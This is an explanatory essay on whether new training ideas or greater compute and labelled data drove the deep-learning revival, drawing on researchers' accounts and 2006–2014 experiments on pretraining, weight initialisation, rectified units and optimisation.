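# New ideas versus more compute and data as the cause of the deep learning revival

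## What happened between 1986 and 2012, and what is in dispute

Deep learning is a family of AI methods that train neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units, on large numbers of examples. It became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, and later to AI as a whole. Its central training procedure, backpropagation, is much older. A 1986 paper made backpropagation popular, but most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in it by the late 1990s. The networks that later dominated the field were still trained with it.

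There are two competing explanations for why neural networks came back. One is that the methods of the 1980s were good enough but needed faster computers and more labelled data (examples paired with the correct answer). The other is that networks with many layers did not train properly until researchers solved a few specific problems, mostly after 2006. The answer matters for forecasting because hardware trends should roughly indicate when a stalled approach will revive if it lacks only computing power, but not if it lacks an idea. A forecaster who gets this history wrong is likely to misjudge which of today's disappointing methods to write off.

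### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies each output from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function *f* to the sum, giving *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). The function has to be nonlinear, since a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Older networks mostly used smooth S-shaped curves such as the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Later ones use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" layers, and a network with several of them is deep. There is no agreed minimum number. Schmidhuber (2014) reported in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* that he had asked experts where shallow learning ends and got no conclusive answer.

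A network's weights hold what it has learned, and they start out random. In gradient descent, the training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and works out for each weight whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Backpropagation makes this practical by working backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's gradients from those of the layer above. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

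In backpropagation, the chain rule multiplies the error signal at each layer by a weight times the slope of the activation function. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds one quarter, so along a path through ten logistic layers with weights of one, the signal shrinks to a millionth of its size or less, and the lowest layers hardly learn. With large weights, the signal can grow very large instead. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this problem of vanishing and exploding gradients in his 1991 diploma thesis. A ReLU has a slope of one whenever it is active, which removes one source of the shrinkage.

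Convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun developed at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, need fewer weights than fully connected networks. A unit connected to every pixel of a grey image 256 pixels square needs 65,536 weights. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the image and applies the same weights at each position, so a window of 10 by 10 pixels needs only 100, and a pattern learned in one part of the image can be recognised in another. "Pooling" layers then merge neighbouring outputs, so that small shifts of the object make little difference. *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a 2013 news article in Communications of the ACM, attributes the early success of these networks on weak computers to their small number of weights.

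A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them does not show that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore hold back a test set and report the error on that. A network is overfitting when its test error is much higher than its training error, and the simplest remedy is more training data.

Two test sets recur in this history. MNIST consists of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing; by 2003 a convolutional network got only 0.4 per cent of those wrong. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 to collect pictures of nearly every kind of object, and her team ended up with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that she and a student first estimated that labelling would take more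 than 18 years, and that online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk cut this to two years. From 2010 she ran an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images.

### From enthusiasm to neglect and back

Several people discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but it was the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that attracted many researchers to the method. The most visible results that followed came from Bell Laboratories, where Yann LeCun's convolutional networks learned to read handwriting. By the late 1990s, a system built on these networks was reading over 10 per cent of the cheques in the United States.

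Elsewhere, progress was limited. Extra hidden layers often brought no measurable benefit, and according to Schmidhuber many practitioners took comfort in a theorem that a single hidden layer, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function. Many also believed that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights that no small change could improve. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write in a *Nature* review that by the late 1990s computer-vision and speech researchers ignored neural networks and the machine-learning community had largely given them up. The neglect was mainly academic, and banks and psychologists had not given up on neural networks.

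Academics preferred support vector machines. These programs compare a new input with stored training examples, using a similarity measure that the designer picks in advance, and learn only one layer of weights. They took less expertise to run than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. But they worked poorly on raw data such as pixels. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Pixel by pixel, two Samoyeds in different poses may have less in common than a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose. Specialists therefore designed measurements by hand, called features, that were meant to capture what matters in an image regardless of pose, and the program learned how to weight them.

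In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet his Bell Labs colleague Larry Jackel that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks trained with backpropagation. The Understanding AI piece describes a Princeton lecture that, as late as 2008, left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

By then the revival had begun. Around 2006, a group of researchers brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, including Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, published ways of training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data. Each layer learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. After this stage, which they called pretraining, the researchers added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled data with backpropagation. In 2009 the method, run on graphics processors (GPUs, chips built for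 video games that do many simple calculations at once), broke a record in speech recognition. In 2012 a convolutional network, trained on GPUs without pretraining, almost halved the best competing error rate in the ImageNet contest, and computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

### The two explanations at their strongest

Hinton himself has bluntly made the case for computers and data. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, he said that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow, and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, for backpropagation to work well. The winning network of 2012 supports his view. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say it had a few novelties but call it "basically" a convolutional network of the kind LeCun had been developing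 for years. The conspicuous difference was its size, 60 million weights compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 document reader.

There is also evidence from before the revival. Bengio and colleagues recall that a few speech researchers using special-purpose hardware had already matched the best methods of their day with neural networks. The old theoretical worry that training would get stuck in poor local minima also faded as networks grew. LeCun and colleagues report that such minima are rarely a problem in large networks, where training runs from different starting points nearly always end at solutions of similar quality. On this account, the critics of the 1990s wrongly generalised from small networks to all networks.

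Defenders of new ideas can answer that researchers had no working method for training deep networks, and so had nothing to scale up. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote that deep networks appeared not to have been successfully trained before 2006, and that all the later successes had used new ways of setting the initial weights or new training mechanisms. Vanishing gradients also limit what faster computers can achieve. If each extra layer cuts the error signal to a quarter, and learning in the lowest layer slows in proportion, a computer a million times faster can train only about ten more layers in the same time. Schmidhuber estimates that desktop computers have become about a million times faster since the early 1990s, and says this lets errors travel a few layers further in reasonable time but does not fundamentally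 overcome the problem.

The date of 2006 is less secure than the argument. Convolutional networks with several layers had already trained well enough to read cheques, as Hinton acknowledges in his lecture. Schmidhuber adds that his 1991 system could learn across hundreds of layers. But that system depended on a form of unsupervised pretraining, so even if it undermines the date, it supports the claim that plain backpropagation needed something more.

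Some people give both explanations. In the lecture where Hinton blames slow computers and small datasets, he also says that deep networks were "not sensibly initialized", with starting weights typically so small that the gradients vanished. The disagreement is over how much this mattered. Better starting weights may have made deep networks possible, or they may have been helpful but unnecessary for a large enough plain network.

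Some of the changes do not fit clearly under either new ideas or more compute and data. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as shifted or stretched images that keep their labels. This change in training procedure is an idea, but it works by creating more labelled data, which takes computing power. Software is also hard to classify. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, gives much of the credit for the field's progress to free programming frameworks, among them Theano of 2010, which derived gradients automatically and spared researchers an error-prone chore. Such frameworks let more people try more things, but add no arithmetic speed of their own and no new learning principle. Schmidhuber describes the fast GPU versions of convolutional networks as a breakthrough in "efficient coding" but not in the scientific sense. Benchmarks are hard to classify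 too, since the ImageNet contest supplied training data and was also a public scoreboard that sceptics found hard to dismiss.

### What "what caused it?" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One question is whether the revival would still have happened in 2012 without a particular factor. Backpropagation was necessary in this sense. GPUs and ImageNet probably were too, because Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained such a large network in the early 1990s, and that even with a supercomputer he would have had too few images to train it on. But several factors can be necessary at once, so proving that GPUs were necessary does not show that the new ideas were unnecessary.

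To judge whether more compute and data were sufficient, we can imagine a 1989 laboratory that keeps its own methods but has the graphics cards and labelled images of 2012. The real disagreement between the two explanations is over how far that laboratory would get, and later researchers could partly test this by running old networks on new machines. Labelled images were not enough for the first methods tried on them. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, but results improved little from one year to the next.

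A historian may care more about what changed just before 2012. Backpropagation was popularized in 1986, so it is not one of those changes. The other candidates all appeared between 2006 and 2012. Layer-by-layer pretraining dates from 2006, as does CUDA, the Nvidia software that opened GPUs to general programming. ImageNet appeared in 2009, the influential papers on ReLUs in 2010 and 2011, and dropout, a technique that curbs overfitting by switching off random units during training, in 2012. These dates are too close together to separate the candidates' effects by timing alone. Hardware had also been improving steadily throughout the period, and may simply have become powerful enough by 2012.

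That leaves shares, the question of what fraction of the improvement each factor produced. It sounds the most scientific of the four and is the hardest to pin down, because the factors interact. Suppose that a new idea helps only slightly on a small scale and a great deal on a large one, with these invented error rates:

| | Slow computer, few labels | Fast computer, many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 30% | 20% |
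| Old method plus new idea | 29% | 10% |

The error falls by 20 points in all. If the idea is added first, it reduces the error by one point and the added scale reduces it by 19. If the scale is added first, each reduces it by ten. The idea's share is therefore 5 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on the order, and no further measurement will settle which. One convention, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and would give the idea 27.5 per cent. That is a fair way to split a bill, but it adds no information about causes to the table. A researcher who tried the idea in 1995 would have seen a gain of one point and might sensibly have dropped it, even though removing it from the finished system in 2012 would have doubled the error.

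Pretraining is a real example of the opposite. It helped most when labels were scarce, and LeCun and colleagues write that once deep learning was re-established, pretraining turned out to have been needed only for small datasets. By the table's measure, its share in a large image classifier would be close to zero. LeCun and colleagues nevertheless credit unsupervised learning with a "catalytic effect" in reviving interest in deep networks, and Bengio and colleagues say that pretraining was historically important in overcoming the accepted belief that such networks were hard to train.

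## What the researchers involved said caused it

Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986 and supervised the two students who built the winning network of 2012. He explained several times why backpropagation had disappointed people. Before 2012 he mostly blamed the method itself, but he increasingly blamed the computers and datasets afterwards.

### Hinton before 2012

On a lecture slide from about 2007, headed *What is wrong with back-propagation?*, Hinton listed three faults in the algorithm. It requires labelled data, when almost all data is unlabelled, it is very slow in networks with several hidden layers, and it can get stuck in poor local optima. Hinton had a remedy to offer, the layer-by-layer pretraining that he and others had recently published.

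By about 2010 Hinton had dropped part of this explanation. His talk abstract, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, does not mention slow computers. In it he wrote that deep networks fell out of favour because researchers could not easily get enough labelled data to train many millions of weights, and because they found it difficult to optimise those weights well. He suggested two solutions: pretraining, and a better optimiser such as James Martens's "Hessian-free" method, which takes account of the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope.

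After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Geoffrey Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on the podcast *Machine Learning*, that he had also promoted faster hardware. He recalled telling an audience of a thousand at a 2009 conference to buy Nvidia GPUs because the chips would run their programs about thirty times as fast. If he remembers correctly, he already considered fast chips important, but as something to use alongside the new training methods.

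### Hinton after 2012

In his 2012 online course, Hinton put slow computers and small datasets first and added that researchers had set the initial weights badly. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Gao, records a later version of his explanation with four causes: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers initialised the weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of nonlinearity (activation function). Two of these causes are shortages and two are mistakes of method. The later version describes larger shortages than the 2012 course did, by a factor of ten for data and a thousand for computers, so neither set of numbers can be much more than a figure of speech.

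Hinton went further in his own 2018 Turing Award talk, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, saying that most of the explanations people had given for backpropagation's failure were wrong and that local optima "wasn't the problem". He did not mention that he had once blamed local optima himself. He listed pretraining, dropout and rectified linear units as technical advances that specialists care about, but called computing power "the deciding factor". He said much of the credit belonged to people who collected big databases, such as Fei-Fei Li, and people who made computers faster, such as the chip designer David Patterson. In his later interview with Mitchell, he called the activation function and the methods for preventing overfitting "little problems". Hinton now thinks that he and his colleagues had more or less solved the problem in the 1980s without knowing it.

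Part of this change is only in how Hinton described the problem. In 2007 he saw that labels were scarce and concluded that the field needed a method that could do without them. After ImageNet, he could describe the same scarcity as a dataset that was too small. Similarly, "backpropagation is slow in deep networks" and "our computers were too slow" can both describe the same slow training run. The descriptions differ in whether he thought the algorithm or the resources needed fixing.

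The claim about local optima is different because he withdrew it after large networks trained well without getting stuck. This is the most informative part of his testimony, since he had used the claim to argue for his own research programme. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind the 2012 network, has explained why only experience could settle the matter. In 2015 remarks quoted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he said that theory gives no reason to expect the optimisation to succeed, "and yet it does". He also explained how badly chosen starting weights can prevent a network from learning, which suggests that he did not consider initialisation a minor matter.

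Hinton's later account is also somewhat more credible because parts of it go against his own interest. He credits people outside his laboratory and plays down pretraining and dropout, both of which he helped to develop. He told Mitchell that dropout improved the 2012 result by about one per cent. But his conclusion that "backprop was the way to do it" flatters him, since he co-wrote the 1986 paper. He has also changed his mind about backpropagation before, so his confidence at any one time is not much of a guide. He told Mitchell that in the 1980s he withdrew at the last minute as an author of the books that presented it, because he thought it "a silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines, a type of network that learns by a different, statistical method.

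More basically, Hinton's experience did not show him how a 1980s network would have done with the resources of 2012. His laboratory changed its methods and its resources at about the same time, so he saw only that the combination worked. His Toronto colleague David Duvenaud described the general problem in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). He compared deep learning to engineering before physics, when someone adds pillars to a bridge that fell down, the bridge stays up, and pillars become the fashion. The builder can truthfully report that the bridge stayed up after the pillars were added, but may not know whether it needed them.

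### LeCun on hardware, software and reception

Yann LeCun gave a broader list of causes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), a paper for chip designers. He blamed the decline of the 1990s on slow computers, the small number of applications that justified the cost of collecting large labelled datasets, the effort of writing neural-network software, and many institutions' reluctance to release their code. He attributed the revival to improved methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and open-source libraries.

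LeCun lists "improved methods" first among the causes of the revival, but he does not list a missing method among the causes of the decline. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that rectified linear units and dropout made it possible to train networks of about a dozen layers with labels alone, so new ideas seem to have removed an obstacle. Perhaps he left that obstacle out of the causes of the decline because nobody in 1995 could have named it.

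His figures do show how large the shortage of computing power was. A typical research workstation of the 1990s performed about 10 million arithmetic operations a second, and training a simple convolutional network to read handwritten characters could take weeks. The GPUs he credits perform on the order of a trillion operations a second, 100,000 times as many.

LeCun also thinks that slow hardware can hold back new ideas. From the 1950s to the 1980s, neural-network models used units that were either on or off, largely because multiplication was slow and such units need only addition. Backpropagation does not work with these units because it needs an activation function with a slope. LeCun says smooth functions became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second, and he gives this as one reason why backpropagation did not emerge until the late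 1980s. If he is right, some of the credit for new ideas such as backpropagation belongs to faster hardware.

LeCun does not claim that speed is enough. His group at Bell Laboratories built a chip called ANNA that ran a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the day, with similar accuracy. It came close to commercial use, but the developers eventually chose software on more conventional processors. ANNA is weak evidence against the hardware explanation, because it sped up running a network, while the bottleneck in research was training one. LeCun concludes that earlier special-purpose chips failed partly because they were inflexible, whereas GPUs were widely available, programmable and well supported by software. He makes a similar point about code. He and Léon Bottou began writing a neural-network simulator in 1987, but it became open source only in 2002,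 when few people still wanted one. The libraries of the 2010s came with the engineering tricks already built in, so other laboratories could easily repeat the record results.

Some useful changes became so standard that participants leave them out of their lists. Neither Hinton's four points nor LeCun's two lists include the change from squared error to cross-entropy, for example. Networks of the 1980s usually minimised the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Later classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If a logistic output unit produces *y* when the answer is *t*, backpropagation sends down a signal of (*y* − *t*) × *y*(1 − *y*) with half the squared error, and *y* − *t* with cross-entropy. When the network outputs 0.01 and the answer is 1, the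 signal has a size of about 0.0098 with half the squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy. The older network therefore learns about a hundred times more slowly from the examples on which it is most wrong, and switching to cross-entropy requires no extra computing power.

Both men also say that other researchers were slow to listen. Hinton recalled that a leading machine-learning conference rejected a paper of his because it had already accepted one on deep learning. He said a computer-vision conference also rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues that beat the best existing results, and that one reviewer objected that it taught nothing about vision because everything in it was learned. These accounts come from researchers whose approach won, and authors tend to remember rejections. If the accounts are accurate, though, resistance from other researchers caused some of the delay, independently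 of algorithms or chips. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun had realised his methods could win the ImageNet contest and had tried to interest his students and postdocs, but they all declined.

The sceptics also reasonably objected that reading digits is not the same as recognising objects in high-resolution photographs. They changed their minds quickly when the 2012 result met this objection. Hinton named Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman as vigorous opponents who conceded at once, and said that within about a year Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's. They had been waiting for a convincing result on real images rather than a new theory, and that result required at least a large dataset and enough computing power to use it.

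### Schmidhuber on hardware and priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber disputes much of the usual history, including who deserves credit, but he also stresses hardware. In a section of *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", he argues that the recent successes of algorithms from the last millennium would have been impossible without faster machines. He estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, the same money bought about 160,000 times as much computing in 2012 as in 1986, which is between Hinton's "thousands" and "millions".

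Schmidhuber dates rectified linear units to work by Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969, the basic convolutional design to Fukushima in 1979, an early form of dropout to 1990, and unsupervised pretraining to his own work in 1991. If these dates are right, most of the ideas treated as new between 2006 and 2012 had already been published, so a lack of inventions cannot explain why the revival took so long.

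That argument proves less than it seems to. Most researchers in the 1990s used S-shaped activation functions even though Fukushima had published an alternative. An idea can't improve results until people use it, so the date when researchers adopted an idea explains more about the revival than the date when someone first had it. Schmidhuber also has a stake in the early dates, and he acknowledges that documenting his own team's work so prominently may seem to imply a conflict of interest. He holds that the field needed both the ideas and the hardware, and that the ideas were ready first. He regards vanishing gradients as the fundamental problem of deep learning, and credits his group's designs of the 1990s with overcoming it in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input.

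### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher, draws a general argument from this kind of history. He says researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem is almost the only way to improve a program. But the price of computation keeps falling, and far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress later levels off, partly because the knowledge makes programs more complicated and less able to exploit faster machines. He concludes that general methods that make use of computation win in the end by a large margin, and that the two most important kinds are search and learning.

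He supports this with four examples. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later moved the field further from relying on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks.

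In the essay, Sutton argues against researchers who build knowledge about chess or vision into their programs. People often cite it as support for the view that computing power matters more than ideas, but backpropagation, better starting weights and rectified linear units contain no such knowledge, so they belong on his side of the argument. He writes that speech recognition improved once researchers had far more computing power and had also found a way to use it well. The two explanations of the revival disagree about whether finding that way was the hard part, and Sutton does not try to settle this. In all his examples, a general method eventually won, so to learn how reliable the pattern is, one would also have to count the general methods that received much more computing power and still failed.

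A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that most machine-learning problems still needed a human to design a specific network architecture before learning would go well. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both men, Brooks denied that the famous successes were ever pure search and learning, since human design choices made them work. Sutton's own example from vision supports Brooks. Sutton says modern networks use "only" convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution builds in the human knowledge that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

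The writer Michael Nielsen looked more closely at the chess example. Deep Blue, the program that won in 1997, examined up to about 200 million positions a second and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which drew on expert knowledge. One of these, a rule for valuing rooks behind certain pawns, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He accepts that AlphaZero, a later program that started with only the rules and taught itself, supports Sutton, but he guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

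Nielsen mainly objects to Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. Even if Sutton is right about the long run, his argument is little help to a researcher choosing a method for the next decade, and Nielsen thinks hybrid methods often win in the meantime. He adds that the pattern does not hold for computing in general. In factoring large whole numbers, he says, better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips.

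## Experiments that tested new training ideas, 2006 to 2014

Experiments can partly separate the effects of better methods from those of faster machines, which the researchers' recollections could not do. Between 2006 and 2014, several groups changed one part of the training procedure while keeping the dataset, and sometimes the number of training steps, the same. When the error fell, it was because of the changed procedure. These comparisons are the best evidence that neural networks needed something besides faster computers.

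### Pretraining one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, built a deep network out of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each of these has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. The training program shows the machine an image, works out which hidden units switch on, uses those units to reconstruct the image, and then works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It changes the weight between pixel *i* and hidden unit *j* by

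Δ*w* = ε(⟨*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ⟩data − ⟨*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ⟩reconstruction),

where each bracket is how often the pixel and the unit are on together, and ε is a small step size. Once the first layer has learned, the program freezes its weights, treats the activity of its hidden units as a new dataset, and trains the next layer on that. Each layer has its own learning signal, so no error has to travel down through the whole network.

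Hinton and colleagues tested layer-by-layer training on a version of MNIST in which the program has no built-in information that the pixels form a grid. Their network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. It got 2.49 per cent of the test digits wrong after the layer-by-layer stage and 1.25 per cent wrong after a long final stage that adjusted all the layers together. The best support vector machine got 1.4 per cent wrong, and the best network trained by backpropagation got 1.51 per cent wrong.

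The pretrained network's win over the support vector machine on a standard test was good publicity, but it beat backpropagation by only 26 images out of 10,000. Older changes to backpropagation had made a bigger difference. Hinton and colleagues list a similar backpropagation network, trained with squared error, at 2.95 per cent, so cross-entropy and a carefully chosen penalty on large weights had roughly halved the error without any pretraining. Convolutional networks, which use the grid arrangement of the pixels, already had an error rate of 0.95 per cent.

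A gap of 26 images could also be luck, because the same network's error changes with its random starting weights. To account for this, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, trained networks on MNIST from up to 400 different starts. Pretraining reduced the average error from 1.81 to 1.41 per cent with one hidden layer, and from 1.77 to 1.37 per cent with two, while the variation between starts was only about 0.1 percentage points. The difference was larger in deeper networks, as the error kept falling up to four hidden layers with pretraining but rose after two without it. The researchers could not get a five-layer network to train properly without pretraining.

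Another experiment tested whether pretraining helps merely by leaving the weights at a sensible size. The researchers recorded the sizes of the pretrained weights, drew new random weights from the same distribution, and trained from there. The errors were 1.94 and 1.69 per cent, close to those from an ordinary random start, so pretraining had evidently found a useful arrangement of weights. It seemed to work mainly by reducing overfitting, because deeper pretrained networks often fitted the training examples less closely but still did better on new ones.

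Erhan and colleagues tested whether enough labelled data would make pretraining unnecessary. They distorted the MNIST digits to produce a practically endless supply of examples. After ten million updates, the pretrained networks still performed better than the others, and the gap had not narrowed. In early 2010 this was good evidence that data alone could not replace pretraining.

### How large the starting weights should be

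However, the networks without pretraining were at a disadvantage because of their starting weights. Erhan and colleagues drew these weights uniformly from the range between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs to a unit. This was a common rule of thumb, but Glorot and Bengio, from the same Montreal laboratory, worked out that it is a poor choice for deep networks.

Take the weighted sum *s* that a unit computes from its *n* inputs. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and variance Var(*x*), and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance Var(*w*). Each term then has variance Var(*w*)Var(*x*), and the *n* variances add up:

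Var(*s*) = *n* Var(*w*) Var(*x*).

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1. Its slope at zero is one, so it passes small signals on almost unchanged. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by *n* Var(*w*), and *d* layers multiply it by [*n* Var(*w*)]ᵈ. Weights drawn uniformly between −*a* and *a* have variance *a*²/3. With *a* = 1/√*n*, Var(*w*) is 1/(3*n*), so each layer multiplies the variance by 1/3, and nine layers shrink it by a factor of 3⁹, or about 20,000.

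The error signal shrinks in the same way on its way down, except that *n* is then the number of units in the layer above. Keeping both signals steady would require *n*(in) Var(*w*) = 1 and *n*(out) Var(*w*) = 1, which is impossible when the layers differ in width. Glorot and Bengio compromised on

Var(*w*) = 2/(*n*(in) + *n*(out)),

which means drawing weights evenly between plus and minus √(6/(*n*(in) + *n*(out))). For layers of equal width that is √3/√*n*. The remedy is therefore to start with weights about 1.7 times as large.

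Glorot and Bengio chose the best step size for each network separately, and the old starting weights still did worse. A larger step size ought to have compensated for the old weights, because when layers are of equal width, the weight gradients start out about equally small everywhere. The gradient for a weight is the signal arriving from below times the error arriving from above, and with the old weights, low layers have a strong signal and a weak error, while high layers have the reverse. But Glorot and Bengio found that the gradients in different layers became more unequal during training, especially from the old start, which makes it harder for any one step size to suit the whole network.

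The larger weights cut the error of a tanh network with five hidden layers from 27.15 to 15.60 per cent on a synthetic task, naming the simple shapes in an image, for which a program could generate as many training images as needed. The gains on fixed datasets were much smaller. Error fell from 1.76 to 1.64 per cent on MNIST, a difference of 12 digits in 10,000 that would have been easy to dismiss. It fell from 55.9 to 52.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and from 70.6 to 68.6 per cent on grey thumbnails from ImageNet.

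Data mattered even more than initial weights on the shapes task. When Glorot and Bengio trained a five-layer tanh network with the better initial weights on only 100,000 shapes, its error was 50.47 per cent. Training on an unlimited supply of shapes lowered the error by about 35 percentage points, while the better initial weights lowered it by about 12.

Logistic units did worst. With five hidden layers, they got 82.61 per cent of the shapes wrong, when guessing among the nine possible answers would get 89 per cent wrong. Glorot and Bengio's explanation is that the top hidden layer's outputs are not useful early in training, so gradient descent pushes them towards zero. Zero is in the middle of the tanh curve, where the slope is steepest, but at the flat end of the logistic curve, where almost no error signal gets through. A network with four hidden layers slowly escaped from this state after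 about 100 passes of training, but one with five did not escape in the time allowed.

### Rectified linear units

In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) derived the rectified linear unit by imagining each on/off unit replaced with infinitely many copies, all with the same weights but each a little harder to switch on than the last. The expected number of copies that are on is very close to log(1 + e^*x*), a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises almost in a straight line for positive ones. The function max(0, *x*) approximates this curve and is faster to compute.

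Nair and Hinton tested rectified units on NORB, a set of photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, using a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units. On/off units had an error of 23.0 per cent from a random start and 18.7 per cent with pretraining. Rectified units had an error of 17.8 per cent from a random start, so changing the activation function reduced the error more than pretraining did. Using both reduced it to 16.5 per cent. Nair and Hinton also quote an error of 7.2 per cent for an earlier convolutional network, although it used sharper images. Convolution predates the revival, and on this task it probably helped more than either of the new ideas.

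Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, then ran the comparison that did most to undermine pretraining. They trained networks with each activation function on four datasets, with and without pretraining. The figures are test errors in per cent:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Distorted characters | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 82 million | 233,000 |
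| Tanh, random start | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |
| Rectified, random start | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |
| Rectified, pretrained | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |

Pretraining still helped rectified networks a little on the two smaller datasets but made no difference on the two larger ones. Glorot and colleagues also varied the share of the NORB images that had labels. Pretraining helped the rectified network a lot when few images had labels, but the advantage shrank to nothing as the share rose to 100 per cent. The tanh network benefited from pretraining even when every image had a label.

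Pretraining still helped when labelled data was scarce. Glorot and colleagues had 10,000 labelled restaurant reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. A pretrained rectified network predicted the star rating with a typical error of 0.75 stars, compared with 0.83 at best without pretraining.

Rectified units weaken the error signal less than S-shaped units and require less computation. An inactive rectified unit passes back no error, which could hinder training, so Glorot and colleagues also tested the smooth curve log(1 + e^*x*). From a random start, the smooth curve did worse than rectified units on all four datasets. Rectified units also had an advantage on larger problems outside vision. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) trained rectified networks on 300 hours of telephone conversations, without pretraining, and found them more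 accurate than networks with S-shaped units.

### Stuck, or only slow

Erhan and colleagues thought that deep networks without pretraining tended to end up in poor "apparent local minima", places where gradient descent makes no more visible progress. Whether these are real minima matters for the dispute over causes, because a faster computer cannot help gradient descent leave a real minimum but would eventually get it past a point where training had merely become very slow.

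Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, argued that gradient descent was only slow. He compared the error surface to a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the minimum. Large steps make gradient descent bounce between the sides, and small steps move it along the floor so slowly that it can seem to have stopped. Newton's method avoids this by also measuring curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. In each direction it moves a distance equal to the slope divided by the curvature, so it takes long steps along the floor and short ones across it.

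For a network with *N* weights, Newton's method needs an *N* by *N* table of curvatures called the Hessian. A million weights would need a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table down. It needs only the product of the Hessian *H* with one direction *d* at a time, which it can get from two gradients:

*Hd* ≈ [∇*f*(θ + ε*d*) − ∇*f*(θ)]/ε,

where *f* is the error, θ stands for all the weights and ε is a tiny number. A standard procedure called conjugate gradients then uses a series of such products to find a good step. Specialists in optimisation had known the approach for decades, but Martens found that ready-made versions did not work on neural networks, or were far too slow, until he modified them.

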